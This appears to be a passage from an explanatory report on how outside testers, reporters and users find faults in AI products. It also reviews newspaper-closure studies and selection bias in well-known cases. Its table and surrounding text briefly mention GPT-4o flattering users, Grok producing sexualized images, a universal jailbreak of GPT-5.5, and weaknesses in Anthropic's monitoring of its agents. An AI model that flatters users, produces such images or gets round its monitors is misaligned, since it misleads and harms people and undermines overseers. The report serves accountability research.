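*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that filters sent some of the questions evaluators asked Fable 5 to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Published data may not help when this happens. Suppose Fable 5 would answer 90 percent of a test correctly and Opus 4.8 would answer 60 percent. If the filters redirected a fifth of the questions, the tester would record a score of 84 percent. That score is useful to a customer who will face the same filters, but it understates what Fable 5 can do.

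### What happened when local newspapers closed

None of these cases can show how companies would behave without outside scrutiny. Economists have come closer to answering that question by studying towns that lost a newspaper.

*When the local newspaper leaves town* (Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter, 2022) used records of 26,450 federal violations at 10,647 sites belonging to 1,383 public companies. The violations involved areas such as pollution, workplace safety and fraud. According to Good Jobs First, which compiled the records, the study covered 33 daily newspaper closures affecting 45 counties.

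The researchers compared changes in violations and penalties at sites that lost a newspaper with changes at other sites over the same period. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes trends that affect both groups equally. In the three years after a newspaper closed, violations rose by 1.1 percent and penalties by 15.2 percent, relative to other sites.

Economic decline might both close a town's newspaper and lead companies there to cut corners. To test whether this explained the results, Heese and colleagues looked at closures associated with the arrival of Craigslist, a classified-advertising site that took revenue from newspapers but had no obvious effect on factory safety. Misconduct rose after those closures too. The effect was concentrated in counties that had only one newspaper and at sites owned by prominent companies. The study could count only violations that regulators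 detected, so the true increase was probably larger.

*When Spotlights Fade* (Li, Peng and Zhang, 2025) used a similar method on 247 newspaper closures and about 947,000 financial advisers. After a closure, local advisers became 19 percent more likely to commit misconduct. If five advisers in every 1,000 would otherwise have done so, about six did. Misconduct also had less effect on whether an adviser left the job, which suggests that exposure had been part of the punishment. Further tests indicated that misconduct itself had increased, not just its detection.

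Research on other kinds of coverage is mixed. *The Effect of Newspaper Entry and Exit on Firm Behavior* reports that companies around Boston became more likely to misstate their finances after the *Wall Street Journal* closed its bureau there in 2009. But Heese and colleagues cite an earlier study in which companies didn't change executives' pay in response to press coverage.

These results apply only loosely to AI. Federal agencies could fine the companies that Heese and colleagues studied, whereas a flattering chatbot may break no law. The result for counties with one newspaper is still useful. If somebody stops testing ChatGPT's answers in English, plenty of other people will notice the same faults, but only one team may be testing safety in Kiswahili, and losing it would matter much more.

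Nobody seems to have published a comparable count of AI fixes broken down by who found the fault. Lists of AI incidents are a poor substitute because they can include published tests, so more testing can make AI look more dangerous even if the products haven't changed. For example, the OECD's incident monitor added the Oversight Board's study to its list (OECD, *AI Chatbots Amplify Government Censorship, Restricting Global Free Expression*, 2026).

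### What users find and what contracted evaluators find

OpenAI's account of the flattery episode helps explain why users noticed it before any outside professional did. The safety tests that could block a launch focused mostly on malicious users. OpenAI used outside red teamers for frontier models and risky new products, but it expected this update to be fairly subtle. Contracted evaluators can, however, examine systems and documents that the public never sees.

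| Fault | Who found it | Could other outsiders have found it? |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery in GPT-4o | Users, after release | Contracted evaluators could have, if OpenAI had asked them to look |
| Sexualized images from Grok | Users and victims; AI Forensics measured the scale | Contracted evaluators could have, with a few requests before release |
| Meta's rules on children | Reuters, from an internal document | Contracted evaluators could have, if Meta had shown them the rules |
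| A universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 | Britain's AI Security Institute | Skilled jailbreakers probably could have, after release |
| Weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring of its AI agents | METR, working inside the company | Unlikely |
| Uncertainty missing from Anthropic's public risk report | METR, from the private version | Only through a leak |

Contracted evaluators can find problems before a model is released. OpenAI could respond to the GPT-5.5 jailbreak before customers got the model, whereas the flattering version of GPT-4o reached the public before the company fixed it. But contracted evaluators look for what their agreement covers, while users can test anything else and publish without permission.

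Companies could combine these strengths by giving contracted evaluators a regular summary of users' complaints. An evaluator with access to Claude Code's change log, for example, might have matched the complaints of March and April to the lower reasoning setting within days.

### Why famous successes mislead

GPT-4o, Meta's rules and Grok became well-known examples partly because the companies backed down. Reporters have less to write about when a company ignores a complaint, and the tester may never mention it again.

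Suppose outsiders report 1,000 faults in a year, and companies fix 200, including 120 they would have fixed anyway. The reports caused 80 fixes, a success rate of 8 percent. If newspapers cover 20 of the reports, including 15 that led to a fix, their readers will see a success rate of 75 percent.

Outside scrutiny can give a company new information or put pressure on it, and prominent cases also make the two easy to confuse. Meta had approved its own rules, Anthropic had written its own hidden limit, and xAI could see what Grok was posting. Outsiders told these companies little about their products that they didn't know or couldn't easily have seen, but made it harder for them to carry on. In the case of ChatGPT's shared-link flaw, however, the researchers seem to have given OpenAI new information. A hobbyist with 200 readers has too small an audience to put pressure on a company, but can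 still inform it with a good bug report if one competent person there reads it.

Famous cases can also understate the effect of scrutiny. If a company drops a bad feature because it expects reporters to find it, the public never hears about the feature. The newspaper studies suggest that this kind of deterrence exists.

A fairer measure would start with every fault outsiders report, not just the ones that make the news. Researchers could draw a random sample from the shared reporting center that Longpre and colleagues proposed, then repeat each test after 90 days. Companies would also have to disclose whether they already knew about each fault and had scheduled a fix, because outsiders can't learn that by testing.
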